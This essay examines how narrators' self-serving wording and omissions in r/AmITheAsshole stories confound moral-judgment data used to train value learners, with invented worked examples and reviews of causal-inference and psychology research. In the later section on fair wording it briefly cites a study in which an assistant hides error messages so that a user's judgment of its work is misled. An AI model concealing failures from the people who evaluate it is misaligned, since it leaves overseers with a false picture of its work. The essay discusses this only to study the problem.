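# Narrator Framing as a Confounder in Moral Judgment Data from Advice Forums

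## Advice-forum verdicts and why their wording is not random

r/AmITheAsshole is a forum on the discussion site Reddit where people describe a conflict from their own lives and ask strangers who was in the wrong. Readers answer with a short code and their reasons, and after 18 hours a bot attaches one of the codes to the story as its official label. Researchers have turned the archive into a common source on everyday morality, and some of them use it to train and test value learners, which are models that predict or apply human moral judgments. The difficulty is that the person who tells the story is also a party to the quarrel. That person, the narrator, decides what readers hear and in what words, and a model trained on the stories may take a narrator's self-defence for information about right and wrong.

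### How a story gets its verdict

Marc Beaulac, a photographer, started the forum in June 2013 after a dispute over an office thermostat. According to Reagle (2025), in *A history of the advice genre on Reddit*, he had tried several times to post his question on r/AskReddit, a general question forum, but could not make it fit the rules. In his first post, he explained that he had to wear a suit, while a colleague came to work in "designer clothes fit for going to the beach on a hot day" and complained of the cold. He told her to put on a sweater and left the air conditioning running. Even in this first story, the description of the colleague's clothes combines a relevant fact with a dig at her. Her light clothing matters to the dispute because she could add a layer and he could not take one off, but the mention of the beach mainly makes her look silly.

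The forum has since added rules. A title must begin with "AITA" ("Am I the asshole?") or "WIBTA" ("Would I be the asshole?"), and the conflict must be non-violent. The forum also asks narrators to "give us both sides of the story", in a description quoted in Gordon's *How ‘Am I the Asshole?’ became the internet’s most profound query*. The readers who vote (the judges) then reply with one of five codes.

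| Code | Phrase | Who was wrong | Usual two-way grouping |
|---|---|---|---|
| YTA | You're the asshole | The narrator | Against the narrator |
| NTA | Not the asshole | The other party | For the narrator |
| ESH | Everyone sucks here | Everyone | Against the narrator |
| NAH | No assholes here | No one | For the narrator |
| INFO | Not enough info | The judge needs more facts | Left out |

*Intergroup Bias Predicts Expressions of Social Judgment and Empathy in the r/AmITheAsshole* (Hou, Daumé and Rudinger, 2026) lists seven codes, including "would be" forms of YTA and NTA for narrators who have not acted yet. Only top-level comments, which reply directly to the story, count. Readers vote these comments up or down, and the bot displays the code from the highest-scoring one as the verdict (Nguyen, Lyall and colleagues, *Mapping Topics in 100,000 Real-Life Moral Dilemmas*).

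The official verdict is the code of a single winning comment. A story that split the judges almost evenly can receive the same NTA verdict as one on which nearly all of them agreed. To measure the split, researchers have to count the codes across comments themselves. The usual two-way grouping also loses information, because it counts both NTA (the other party is at fault) and NAH (nobody is at fault) as acquittals of the narrator.

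### Why researchers use the forum

The forum appeals to researchers partly because of its size. Nguyen and colleagues kept 108,307 posts from its first seven years. Yudkin, Goodwin and colleagues (2025), in *A large-scale investigation of everyday moral dilemmas*, used 369,161 posts and 11 million comments, and Hou and colleagues used 456,200 posts and almost 37 million top-level comments from 2014 to 2022. The steady supply of new posts also helps researchers who test language models. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) uses 2,939 posts from the first three months of 2025, a period chosen to reduce overlap with text the models might have seen in training.

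Advice forums also appeal to researchers because the dilemmas are realistic. Much of moral psychology rests on invented cases such as the trolley problem, in which someone must decide whether to sacrifice one person to save five. Few people ever face such a choice, but family disputes, such as trouble with in-laws at a wedding, are common. Botzer, Gu and Weninger (2021), in *Analysis of Moral Judgement on Reddit*, add that anonymity makes both the stories and the verdicts franker, and that voting lets many people take part in one judgment.

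Nguyen and colleagues also count it as a strength that an involved party presents the problem. They point out that deciding how to frame a moral question is often an important issue in itself, and that participants given ready-made laboratory dilemmas don't get to do it. This is a good reason to prefer the forum for studying how people argue about morality, but it is less helpful for teaching a model which conduct people condemn, because the narrator's framing becomes part of the training data.

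### What the narrator decides

Before any judge reads a story, the narrator has decided whether to post it, which facts to include, and how to word them. These decisions affect the data in different ways, though they are easily lumped together as bias.

Posters are a self-selected group, since people who feel sure they were right or wrong have little reason to ask. Beaulac explained in WHYY's *What’s fueling the rise of AITA* that he wanted a judgment from outside his social circle before he spoke up, and the one person who answered him thought he sounded right. Giorgi, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Author as Character and Narrator*, allow that people may be less open-minded and post to determine "(or convince themselves)" that they hold the moral high ground. Moderators also filter posts, and according to Reagle they now forbid stories about romance, sex, health, revenge and violence.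 It is uncertain how much all this distorts the range of conflicts. Yudkin and colleagues asked a representative sample of 510 Americans about their moral dilemmas and found similar ones. This suggests that the subjects of the forum's quarrels are not unusual, but it leaves open whether people who take a quarrel to the forum describe it as others would.

Omission means leaving out a relevant fact. Some of it is unavoidable, since judges have, in Gordon's words, "only 3,000 characters of information", and the posts that Hou and colleagues analysed averaged about 2,400. Judges can seek missing facts by voting INFO or asking a question, and narrators sometimes answer in the comments. Those answers improve the verdict, but a dataset that pairs only the original post with the final label may then contain verdicts that rest on facts missing from the text. Gordon also reports that the moderators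 believe some stories are fake, more of them "than we'd all hope for", and in those the narrator has invented facts as well as chosen which to include.

Hou and colleagues confirmed that the narrator stated both age and gender in 119,063 of their 456,200 posts, roughly a quarter. In the subset where they also knew the judge's gender, a judge was 3.2 percentage points more likely to side with a narrator of the same gender, after controls for topic, post length and several other features. The gap is modest and observational, but it suggests that a narrator who writes "29F" may be giving some judges a reason for sympathy that has little to do with the dispute.

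Framing is how the narrator tells the facts that made it into the story. It covers word choice, grammatical roles, point of view, order, emphasis and comments about oneself. The underlying problem, as *Moral Sparks in Social Media Narratives* (2023) points out, is that the author of a first-person story is both its narrator and one of its characters, and can steer readers with statements that look objective, for instance through the choice of verb. Framing that makes the narrator look less to blame is self-serving framing, or spin for short. Spin need not be deliberate, since a person who has gone over a quarrel in their head for a week may sincerely remember it in self-serving terms.

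### One quarrel in three versions

An invented case shows the difference between framing and omission. In plain wording it might read:

> I told my sister I would drive her to the airport at five in the morning. I went out the night before, came home at two and slept through my alarm. She rang me four times, then took a taxi and missed her flight. The new ticket cost her $240. She asked me to pay for it and I refused. AITA?

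With self-serving framing, the same facts become:

> I agreed to drive my sister to the airport at five in the morning. I'd been out the night before and didn't get home until two, and my alarm didn't wake me. After four calls she took a taxi, but her flight left without her. Now she expects me to pay $240 for the new ticket, and I've said no. AITA?

The promise has turned into a favour. An alarm fails and a plane leaves, so that the narrator hardly does anything in the middle of the story, and the sister's request has become an expectation. The late night, the missed calls, the price and the refusal are all still there. (A strict reader could object that "expects" goes a shade further than "asked", and would have a point. It is hard to reword a story without touching its facts at all.)

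With an omission, the plain version loses one piece of information:

> I told my sister I would drive her to the airport at five in the morning. I slept through my alarm. She rang me four times, then took a taxi and missed her flight. The new ticket cost her $240. She asked me to pay for it and I refused. AITA?

Every sentence in this text is true, and none of it is spin. However, the text no longer mentions the night out, which was a good reason to blame the narrator for oversleeping. This omission changes the moral content, meaning the facts that bear on who was wrong.

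A sound value learner should treat the alterations differently. The plain and self-serving versions deserve the same verdict because they describe the same conduct. The shortened version may deserve a milder one, and judges who give it a milder one have made no mistake about the story they read, though they have misjudged the real events of that morning, which they never saw. Omission therefore damages the link between real events and verdicts but can leave the link between the facts as told and the verdicts intact, while spin damages both.

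### Confounding

Confounding occurs when two influences on an outcome vary together in the data, so their effects are mixed. Suppose heavy coffee drinkers also smoke more. A doctor who compares them with people who drink little coffee will find more lung disease among the heavy coffee drinkers. Smoking may explain all of it, so the doctor could wrongly blame coffee even if every record is accurate.

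On the forum, the two influences are moral content and framing. A causal diagram, in which each arrow runs from a cause to its effect, makes their relationship easier to follow. It starts with the events, here whatever happened between the two sisters. One arrow runs from the events to the facts told, since even an evasive narrator usually reports much of what occurred. Another runs from the events to the framing, because people describe a missed flight in different words than a forgotten birthday. The events affect the verdict only through what the narrator tells, in the post or in later answers, because the judges were not there.

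The diagram should also include the narrator's sense of guilt, with an arrow from the events to guilt, another from guilt to the framing, and probably one from guilt to the facts told. The direction of guilt's effect is hard to predict, since some guilty narrators word their accounts carefully while others confess early. A final arrow runs from the framing to the verdict through the judges who read it.

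Framing and verdict are now connected along two kinds of path. One goes forward from the wording through the judges to the verdict, and this is the real effect of wording. The other goes back from the wording to the events, directly or through guilt, and then forward through the facts to the verdict. Along this second kind of path, the wording is correlated with the verdict only because it is correlated with the conduct the judges are reacting to.

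A collection of stories and verdicts shows the effect of framing on verdicts only in combination with the influence of the facts on both. If narrators who behaved badly use more spin, spin will appear in stories that earn YTA on the facts, even while it persuades some judges to choose NTA. These tendencies can partly cancel, so the raw association between spin and verdict may be small or point the wrong way. A value learner has no protection against this, since its training rewards whatever predicts the label. Comparing stories with identical facts would remove the confounding, but no two quarrels on the forum are identical, and the same sentences convey both facts and framing.

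### What a coin toss would change

Laboratory research avoids this problem by controlling who reads which wording. *Moral judgments in online discourse are not biased by gender* notes that most research on how a person's age or gender affects the blame they receive has used controlled experiments with questionnaires or vignettes (short invented stories). To study wording this way, an experimenter would write plain and self-serving versions of the airport story and randomly assign each participant to read one. The framing is the treatment, the factor whose effect the experimenter wants to estimate. Randomization removes both arrows into the framing, from the events and from the guilt. If the self-serving version then receives clearly fewer YTA verdicts, the wording is responsible.

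Experiments lose the realism that drew researchers to the forum, because the experimenters choose the quarrel and imitate the spin a defensive narrator would give it.

Randomization can work with real stories, though, and one such experiment bears on how far the forum's votes can be trusted. In *Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments*, Chen, Shin and colleagues (2026) had 2,159 participants each judge two of 135 dilemmas from the forum. Participants gave a verdict and a confidence rating. Some then saw how the forum's votes had split, while a control group did an unrelated task, and everyone judged again. A judgment counted as weakened if the participant changed the verdict or became less confident in it. This happened to 5.3% of judgments in the control group and 15.9% among participants who saw the split, although they had received no argument or new fact.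 Because participants were assigned to the groups at random, Chen and colleagues could attribute the difference to seeing the split.

Judges on Reddit can read other comments before they write their own. Botzer and colleagues warn that the votes are open to path dependency, where early results shape later ones, and Chen and colleagues counted comments instead of votes partly because vote totals lean so heavily towards the majority. The forum also awards points to whoever writes the top comment, which gives judges some reason to guess what the crowd will like. Four hundred votes on a story are therefore weaker evidence than four hundred separate opinions. The votes may also magnify the effect of a narrator's spin, because if the wording persuades the first few judges, later ones can follow them without being much moved by the wording themselves.

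## A worked example: how self-serving wording changes what a model learns

The numbers in this example are invented. An analyst has 1,000 stories from an advice forum. In 500 of them the narrator did something serious, such as breaking a promise and hurting a relative as a result, and in the other 500 something minor, such as turning up late for dinner. The analyst recorded, for each story, the act, whether the wording is plain or self-serving, and whether the verdict went against the narrator, which counts here as blame. We assume for now that all stories about the same act contain the same relevant facts.

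In this example, narrators who behaved worse are more likely to use self-serving wording, which appears in 70% of the serious stories and 30% of the minor ones.

| Act | Wording | Stories | Stories with blame | Blame rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious | Plain | 150 | 120 | 80% |
| Serious | Self-serving | 350 | 175 | 50% |
| Minor | Plain | 350 | 70 | 20% |
| Minor | Self-serving | 150 | 15 | 10% |

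### The raw comparison

Spin lowers the blame rate by 30 points for the serious act and by 10 points for the minor one. The two acts are equally common, so the average effect is 20 points.

An analyst who ignores the act will miss this, because the wording then seems to make no difference. Judges blame the narrator in 120 + 70 = 190 of the 500 plain stories and in 175 + 15 = 190 of the 500 self-serving stories, or 38% of each.

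Keith, Jensen and O'Connor (2020), in *Text and Causal Inference*, call this calculation the "naive" estimator, the mean outcome among treated cases minus the mean outcome among the rest. Confounding makes it misleading here because serious acts attract both more spin and more blame, and the extra blame offsets the benefit of the spin. This is an example of Simpson's paradox, in which pooling groups hides or reverses a trend found in each of them. The two effects cancel exactly only because of the numbers chosen here. If spin appeared in 90% of the serious stories and 10% of the minor ones, with the same four blame rates, judges would blame 46% of self-serving narrators and only 26% of plain ones. Spin would then appear to hurt narrators, although it would still reduce blame for both serious and minor acts.

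The analyst can correct for this by comparing wordings within each act and then averaging the differences, weighted by how common each act is: 0.5 × (−30) + 0.5 × (−10) = −20. This works because the analyst has recorded the act and each act appears in both wordings.

### What a learner infers about the act

Now suppose a value learner receives only the act and the verdict. For the serious act, its best estimate of the blame rate is 0.7 × 50% + 0.3 × 80% = 59%, although judges who read plain accounts blame the narrator 80% of the time. For the minor act, the estimate is 17% instead of 20%. Because the learner has no information about wording, its estimate of how bad each act is includes the effect of wording. The gap between the acts shrinks from 60 points to 42.

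That learner at least puts the acts in the right order. It can fail to do so when narrators excuse some kinds of misconduct more often than others. Take two serious acts, reading a sister's diary and selling her bicycle without asking. For either act, judges blame the narrator 80% of the time when the account is plain and 50% when it is self-serving. Narrators who read the diary can usually say they were worried about their sister, so 70% of them write self-serving accounts, compared with only 20% of those who sold the bicycle. The overall blame rate is 59% for the diary, as before, and 0.2 × 50 + 0.8 × 80 = 74% for the bicycle. The learner therefore rates selling the bicycle as clearly worse, though judges who read plain accounts consider the two acts equally bad.

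For any act with these two blame rates, the score is 80 − 30s, where s is the share of narrators who use spin. Each additional ten percentage points of spin lowers the score by three points. This can even reverse the order of two acts: one that judges blame 70% of the time, and that people always describe plainly, would score as worse than the diary, although plain accounts of the diary draw more blame.

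### A learner that reads the whole story

Most value learners take the full text as input, so they could in principle separate the wording from the act. But training usually minimizes prediction error. With squared error, each story adds the squared difference between the predicted probability of blame and the outcome (1 for blame, 0 otherwise). This error is lowest when the prediction equals the share of similar texts that received blame. That share is 50% for a serious act in self-serving wording and 80% for the same act in plain wording, so the best predictor uses the wording.

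The table compares this learner with the one that receives only the act, and with a fair-wording learner that always gives the blame rate for plain accounts.

| Learner | Serious, plain | Serious, self-serving | Minor, plain | Minor, self-serving | Mean squared error | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act only | 59% | 59% | 17% | 17% | 0.192 | 71% |
| Full text | 80% | 50% | 20% | 10% | 0.181 | 71% |
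| Fair wording | 80% | 80% | 20% | 20% | 0.214 | 71% |

The fair-wording learner has the largest error of the three, so training on these verdicts would push it towards using spin. The last column shows that comparing models by accuracy alone can hide such differences. When the learners must give a yes-or-no verdict, each can do no better than blame the narrator for serious acts and acquit for minor ones. (Where the full-text learner gives 50%, it gets half of the stories right whichever verdict it chooses.) All three therefore score 71%, though they disagree by up to 30 points about the same story.

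A similar problem affects reward models, which learn from human choices to score a language model's answers. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) traces it to features such as length and style, which affect the predicted reward but have no causal effect on the true reward.

More data of the same kind would make the learner's estimate more precise without removing its bias. With 350 serious, self-serving stories, the estimate of 50% has a standard error of about 2.7 percentage points. With 350,000, the standard error falls below 0.1, but the estimate still centres on 50%. *On Training in Imagination* (2026) makes the same point about noisy rewards, where averaging over more samples reduces random error but leaves systematic bias in place. In *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (2026), standard reward models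 improved only marginally with more human comparisons and soon plateaued. The paper attributes this to the additional comparisons reinforcing the models' reliance on spurious features.

### A second world with the same records

In the example so far, which we can call the spin world, stories about the same act contain the same facts, and any difference in blame between plain and self-serving versions comes from the wording. In a second world, the mitigation world, the wording has no effect on judges, but half of the self-serving stories state a mitigating fact that the analyst did not code, and none of the plain stories do. For example, the narrator who overslept had spent the night at the hospital with a child.

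In the mitigation world, judges of the serious act blame 20% of the narrators who state the mitigating fact and 80% of those who do not. The 350 self-serving stories about this act include 175 of each kind, so judges blame 35 + 140 = 175 narrators, or 50%. For the minor act, the rates are 0% and 20%. The 150 self-serving stories include 75 of each kind, so judges blame 0 + 15 = 15 narrators, or 10%. Every number in the analyst's table is unchanged.

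This isn't a far-fetched world. People with a good excuse tend to mention it, and they may well mention it in a self-serving tone.

The two worlds lead to opposite conclusions about the learner. In the spin world, 59% is too low for the serious act, because the facts justify the 80% that plain accounts receive. In the mitigation world, 59% is the right average for the serious stories as told, since 35% of them include an excuse that judges were entitled to count. The gap between the diary and the bicycle could also be legitimate there, if diary readers more often had a real excuse. The analyst cannot determine which world is the true one from records of act, wording and verdict, however many stories they cover.

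An analyst could code the mitigating fact, since a careful reader would find it in the text. That would distinguish these two worlds, but the analyst would then have to be confident that the coding had missed no other relevant fact. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, list a version of this condition among the assumptions that together allow preference labels to be interpreted causally: no unobserved factor may influence both which text a person judges and how they judge it. They point out that ordinary data collection can easily violate this assumption. For example, when people write their own prompts and then rate the answers, medical experts may both ask technical questions and prefer technical replies.

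A more direct test is to rewrite the 500 self-serving stories in plain wording, keeping every stated fact, and give the new versions to judges who have not seen the originals. In the spin world, blame rises from 50% to 80% for the serious act and from 10% to 20% for the minor one, which raises the overall rate from 38% to 62%. In the mitigation world, the overall rate stays at 38%, because the hospital visit is still in the stories and the wording never affected the judgments. A result between 38% and 62% would suggest a mixture of the two.

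The instruction to keep every stated fact is essential. If an editor cut the hospital visit because it sounded like an excuse, blame would rise to 62% in the mitigation world too, and the editor would wrongly conclude that the wording had caused the change.

### General results on what observation can reveal

Invented numbers can be rigged, and one might hope that richer data would expose the difference somewhere. There are general reasons to doubt it.

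Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, prove a result closely related to the two-worlds argument. They consider a user who repeatedly chooses among options that succeed or fail, and learns from the results. A biased user misperceives some results, registering a real success as a success with probability u and a real failure as a success with probability v. An option that truly succeeds at rate μ therefore appears to this user to succeed at rate uμ + v(1 − μ). If u = 1 and v = 0.4, an option that works half the time seems to work 70% of the time. An unbiased user whose option does work 70% of the time will behave identically, provided both users start with the same beliefs and the same rule for choosing. An observer who sees only their choices can only guess which user is biased, however long the observation lasts. In much the same way, an observer who sees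 only verdicts cannot tell judges moved by spin from judges moved by an uncoded excuse.

Biechy and colleagues also show that intervention sometimes helps. Suppose the observer makes an option fail many times in a row. An unbiased user gives up on it, but a user with strong confirmation bias, who discounts bad news more heavily the more confident they already are, keeps choosing it. The same test can fail to distinguish an unbiased user from one who overlooks some successes but registers every failure correctly, because both register the forced failures in the same way. An intervention can separate candidate explanations only if they predict different responses to it. Editing the narrator's age in the forum stories, for example, would not help distinguish the spin world from the mitigation world.

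The difficulty extends well beyond this kind of bias. Ibeling and Icard (2021), in *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference*, show that for causal models in general, causal inference without substantive assumptions is possible only in a set of cases that is negligible in a precise mathematical sense. They also show that assumptions strong enough to allow such inference cannot be verified statistically. *The Causal-Neural Connection* (2021) applies related reasoning to neural networks. For almost any process that generates the data, some network can reproduce the observations perfectly and still differ from that process under intervention. A correct causal diagram can narrow the possibilities, but someone has to supply it.

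Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues (2026), in *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models*, demonstrated the problem with image classifiers. They trained networks on 60,000 images of three digits in which ink hue tracked digit size. The networks made no errors on held-out images of the same kind, but when the researchers edited single digits, the networks' predictions differed from shape-based labels in 26% of cases. They prove that more data from the same source doesn't resolve such ambiguity if the configurations that matter never occur in it. The forum archive is missing one such configuration, the same quarrel with the same facts in different words.

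Their solution is to keep choosing interventions on which the remaining candidate models disagree, and to discard the candidates that turn out wrong. The guarantee holds only if the true model was among the original candidates. A rewriting test has the same weakness. If judges dislike narrators who sound cold, and the plain versions sound cold, they will blame the narrator more for a reason that neither of the worlds described above includes.

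### Predicting verdicts versus judging under fair wording

A value learner in this example could have either of two targets. The first is the probability of blame given the text as the narrator wrote it, or P(blame | facts, wording). The second is the probability of blame if someone made the wording plain without changing the facts, or P(blame | facts, do(wording = plain)). In causal inference notation, "do" means an intervention that changes the wording, whereas conditioning on plain wording only selects the cases that already have it, as Keith and colleagues explain for causal effects generally. For a serious act with self-serving wording in the spin world, the first target is 50% and the second is 80%.

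Someone forecasting the forum's votes should want 50%, but someone advising a person in a quarrel, or scoring a language model's conduct, has good reason to want 80%. Otherwise, users could get a better verdict by wording their accounts better. Moving closer to one target can mean moving further from the other, as the squared errors above show. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2015) warns of the same problem with choices in general: when people err systematically, a model may predict what they do and still fail to identify what they value.

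Ordinary test scores may not show which target a model has learned. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar built preference data in which the true reward depended on an answer's truthfulness and on how well it followed instructions, and varied how strongly the two were correlated in training. As the correlation rose from 0 to 0.9, accuracy on new examples of the same kind fell only slightly, from 69.3% to 67.6%. On examples where the correlation was negative, accuracy fell from 64.5% to 57.8%. Both features mattered to the reward, so the experiment does not directly test spin. But it suggests that a model could score well on forum stories and do worse on neutral reports, where wording and conduct are correlated differently.

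One difficulty with the fair-wording target is that the example assumes, without argument, that plain wording is fair. Goldin and Reck (2018), in *Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects*, ask what choices reveal about preferences when a feature such as which option is the default sways some people's choices. They assume that the feature is irrelevant to people's preferences, that its assignment is independent of who is choosing, that people who choose the same way under both frames choose what they prefer, and that the frame pushes everyone it affects in the same direction. Under these assumptions, the share of people who prefer an option lies between the shares who choose it under each frame.

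Suppose the 80% and 50% for the serious act were shares of judges, with the wording assigned at random. Half of the judges would blame the narrator under either wording and a fifth under neither. Among this consistent 70%, about 71% favour blame. The other 30% change their answer with the wording, and we cannot tell from their votes alone which answer they would stand by. Goldin and Reck's conditions therefore place the share of judges whose settled view is blame between 50% and 80%, and choosing 80% requires a separate argument that plain wording is the better guide. The forum's records do not support even this range, because narrators choose their own wording. In the mitigation world, what looks like a difference in wording also includes a relevant fact.

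Trying more wordings might help, depending on how wording influences people. *Informational Requirements of Nudging* (Benkert and Netzer, 2015) compares two ways of shopping. If a shopper takes the first acceptable item on a list, reordering the list can't reveal which of two acceptable items the shopper prefers. If an online shopper chooses the best available item on the first page of results, and turns to the next page only when nothing on the first is available, two or three well-chosen arrangements are enough to find the best item. Both examples assume the researcher already knows how the shopper decides.

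Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) go further in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They treat behaviour as the product of a person's values and a way of acting on them, and prove that even complete knowledge of the behaviour does not determine the values. For example, a judge who disapproves of broken promises and votes accordingly behaves just like one who approves of them but always votes against their own values. Preferring simple explanations does not rule out the absurd account, because it is about as simple as the sensible one. To infer the values, researchers have to add what they call normative assumptions, which observation alone cannot supply.

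Rewriting a post can therefore measure a 30-point effect of wording, but calling that effect a bias requires judging that the wording should not have counted. That judgment is easy to accept when "I slept through my alarm" becomes "my alarm didn't wake me", but harder when the narrator adds "I feel awful about it", which may be spin or evidence of remorse.

Fair wording also doesn't restore facts that the narrator left out. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) analyse people who judge an AI system's work but see only part of it. In one example, a successful software installation looks the same to the user whether or not the assistant was set to hide error messages. The user's choices therefore cannot reveal a separate value for each case, even with unlimited data and a correct model of what the user believes. Lang and colleagues find that the ambiguity disappears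 in some other cases, even with partial information. But if everyone who overslept after a night out omitted that detail, no number of verdicts on their stories, however the stories were worded, would show what judges think of it.

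## Experiments that hold the events fixed and vary the teller or the wording

The worked example assumed that narrators slant their accounts and that the slant affects readers' judgments. If either assumption were false, the confounding would be too weak to matter much. Psychologists have tested both, mostly without advice forums in mind.

### From role to story

Baumeister, Stillwell and Wotman (1990), in *Victim and perpetrator accounts of interpersonal conflict*, asked each participant to write about a time when someone had made them angry (the victim account) and a time when they had made someone else angry (the perpetrator account). Participants generally made their own behaviour sound meaningful and comprehensible when writing as perpetrators, but tended to make the other person's behaviour sound arbitrary or senseless when writing as victims. Victims also placed the incident in a longer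 history and described continuing harm and grievance, while perpetrators tended to treat it as an isolated event that was now over.

Baumeister and colleagues suggest that this difference may explain how some quarrels start. A victim puts up with several provocations in silence and then reacts to all of them at once. The perpetrator has noticed only the latest and thinks the reaction is excessive. In the airport quarrel, the sister might be angry about years of broken promises while the narrator describes one bad morning, and both could be telling the truth.

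The same people wrote both accounts, so the contrast can't be due to differences between victims and perpetrators as people. It also appears in children. Wainryb, Brehl and Matwin (2005), in *Being Hurt and Hurting Others*, asked 112 children and teenagers, from preschool to tenth grade, for one story about being hurt by a peer and one about hurting a peer. The two kinds of story were equally long and detailed and described similar kinds of harm, but they differed significantly on several measures.

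An obvious objection is that the events themselves differed. Someone trying to remember being angered may well think of an occasion when the other person really did behave senselessly. The same person, trying to remember angering somebody, may choose an occasion when they had a decent excuse. Both accounts could then be accurate. The harms in the children's stories were similar, which limits how much the events could have differed but doesn't rule out a difference, since two children can push a classmate equally hard for very different reasons.

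In *The Construction of Victim and Perpetrator Memories*, Stillwell and Baumeister (1997) had participants read a story while identifying with either the victim or the perpetrator, then retell it in their own words. Everyone read the same text, so the events could not explain differences between the groups. The researchers could also check each retelling against the original, which nobody can do with a forum post. Control participants provided a baseline for the details that people lose or garble in any retelling.

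Across three studies, victims and perpetrators distorted the story to about the same extent, and significantly more than the controls did. They did this mainly by leaving out facts that didn't suit their side. In the table, the first two rows describe the remembered quarrels from the 1990 paper, and the last two describe the retellings from the 1997 paper.

| Part of the account | As perpetrator | As victim |
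|---|---|---|
| Reason for the act | Meaningful and comprehensible | Arbitrary, gratuitous or incomprehensible |
| Time span | A single incident, now closed | A longer history with continuing harm |
| What people added or stressed | Mitigating circumstances and their own kind actions | Details that showed how serious the offence was |
| What people dropped or softened | Facts that pointed to severity and responsibility | The perpetrator's positive actions |

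In one of the studies, participants retold the story three to five days later, and in another, the researchers asked some participants to be as accurate as possible. The same overall pattern appeared in both.

*How Storytelling Shapes Memory and Impressions of Relationship Events* groups the 1990 experiment with research on how people use stories to spread the blame for their own conduct. In the later retellings, victims had no misconduct to excuse but distorted their accounts just as much, which suggests that this motive is only part of the explanation. Forum narrators who feel wronged may therefore be no more reliable than those who suspect they did wrong.

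If narrators behave like these participants, the typical self-serving post resembles the airport story that omits the night out at least as much as the version that blames the alarm. An analyst who rewrote such a post in plainer language could not restore the facts the narrator left out.

It is harder to say how much real narrators slant their accounts. The experiments may understate it, because participants identified with a character who had broken a promise rather than breaking one themselves, and they had no reputation to defend. But forum narrators know that strangers will question them in the comments, and some may include an awkward fact because they expect someone to ask.

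### Who is the subject of the sentence

To learn whether wording changes judgments, researchers have to vary it while keeping the events the same. Niemi and Young (2016), in *When and Why We See Victims as Responsible*, varied the grammar. In their third study, 343 people recruited online read four short accounts of sexual assault. One group read versions in which the victim was the subject of about three quarters of the sentences, and the other group read versions in which the perpetrator was. Participants rated each party's responsibility from 1 to 7, divided 100% of the blame among the victim, the perpetrator and circumstances, and rated whether the perpetrator had used force.

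When the perpetrator was the grammatical subject, victims' share of the blame was about 3 percentage points lower (confidence interval 0.4 to 6.1, d = 0.24), and their responsibility rating was about 0.4 points lower (d = 0.33). Here d is the difference between two group averages divided by the spread of individual answers. By the usual convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 moderate. The effect on perceived force was larger (d = 0.58). The perpetrator's responsibility and share of the blame did not change significantly.

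Niemi and Young had also expected participants' values to matter, and for blame they mattered more than the wording did. People who gave more weight to loyalty, authority and purity blamed victims more. Moral values, politics, gender and religiosity together accounted for 8% of the variation in victim blame, and the wording added 2%. For perceived force, those factors accounted for 9% and the wording added 8%.

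That last result may come partly from a difference in moral content, as with "expects" in the airport story. The researchers meant the chain of events to be identical in both versions, but their sample vignette shows how hard this is. In one version a woman "accompanies" a modelling agent to his studio and "starts to get scared". In the other he "takes her" there and keeps asking, "scaring her". The second version describes a man who leads and frightens someone, so a participant who infers more force from it has understood the text correctly.

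Niemi and Young cite an experiment by Bohner in which passive sentences of the form "X was assaulted by Y", which put the victim first, were associated with higher ratings of the victim's causal responsibility. They also cite research in which people attributed more intention to the subject of a sentence when they judged hurriedly than when they thought carefully. Forum judges can take their time, so this effect may be weaker among those who do.

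In these vignettes, an outside observer describes two other people. A forum post is written in the first person, so "I" is usually the subject of most sentences whether or not the narrator did wrong. A narrator who was badly treated and writes "I agreed, I waited, I paid" resembles the victim in the less favourable version. Researchers have measured grammatical roles in actual posts, but the narrators chose their own grammar, so those roles were not randomly assigned.

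### Calling someone the victim

A cruder way to tilt an account is to label one party the victim. *Victim framing shapes attitudes across diverse contexts* (Flusberg, Donnelly and colleagues, 2026) reports five experiments on this with 2,941 participants in the United States. Each participant read a short news report, largely or wholly invented, about an alleged assault or, in the last experiment, a police shooting. In one version, the headline and a quotation called the accuser the victim. A second version gave that label to the accused, usually as a "victim of false allegations", and a third gave it to neither. The researchers combined ratings such as empathy and responsibility into a support score from 0 to 6 for each party.

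In the first experiment, a female student accused a male student of assault at a party. Support for him averaged 2.77 when the report called him the victim, 2.35 when it used no label and 2.18 when it called her the victim. Support for her averaged more than 4 in all three versions, so the label changed how strongly people took her side but not whose side they took on average.

Across the experiments, switching the label from one party to the other moved support by 0.25 to 0.54 standard deviations where the overall difference was significant. The label had no clear overall effect on support for a man who accused a woman, or on support for the accused in the experiment on assaults between two men or two women.

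For a forum, the more useful comparison is between an accused person labelled the victim and the same person with no label, since this comes closest to comparing self-serving wording with plain wording. The results here are weaker. Calling the accused the victim significantly raised support for them over the unlabelled version only in the first experiment. In the fourth, about domestic violence, most of the change in support came from giving the label to the accuser. In the fifth, support for the police officer rose by about 0.3 points when he was called the victim, but this was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

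The effect was reliable only among participants whom Flusberg and colleagues call "citers". After giving their ratings, all participants copied out the part of the report that had influenced them most and could mention anything else that had mattered. Citers were those who included the victim language in their answers. The table gives the standardized difference between the two labels, first for support for the accuser and then for support for the accused. In the last row, the injured civilian takes the place of the accuser and the officer takes the place of the accused.

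| Case in the report | Citers | Effect among citers | Effect among the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woman accuses man of sexual assault | 36.5% | 0.51 and 0.61 | 0.04 and 0.28 |
| Man accuses woman of sexual assault | 44.3% | 0.50 and 0.61 | −0.08 and 0.05 |
| Sexual assault between two men or two women | 34.3% | 0.51 and 0.54 | 0.12 and 0.03 |
| Woman accuses ex-boyfriend of physical assault | 37.4% | 1.24 and 1.28 | 0.14 and 0.11 |
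| Police officer shoots unarmed civilian | 30.3% | 0.88 and 0.78 | 0.16 and 0.15 |

Flusberg and colleagues explain the pattern by what readers take the label to mean. Citers assume that the writer chose the word for a reason and adjust their support, while other readers miss the hint, reject it or give more weight to the facts. That is plausible, but the table probably exaggerates the label's effect on citers. The researchers assigned the labels at random, but participants sorted themselves into citers and others after reading the report. Participants had more reason to copy out a label that supported the person they were already inclined to believe. The citers in the two conditions would then differ in sympathy even if the label had changed nobody's mind.

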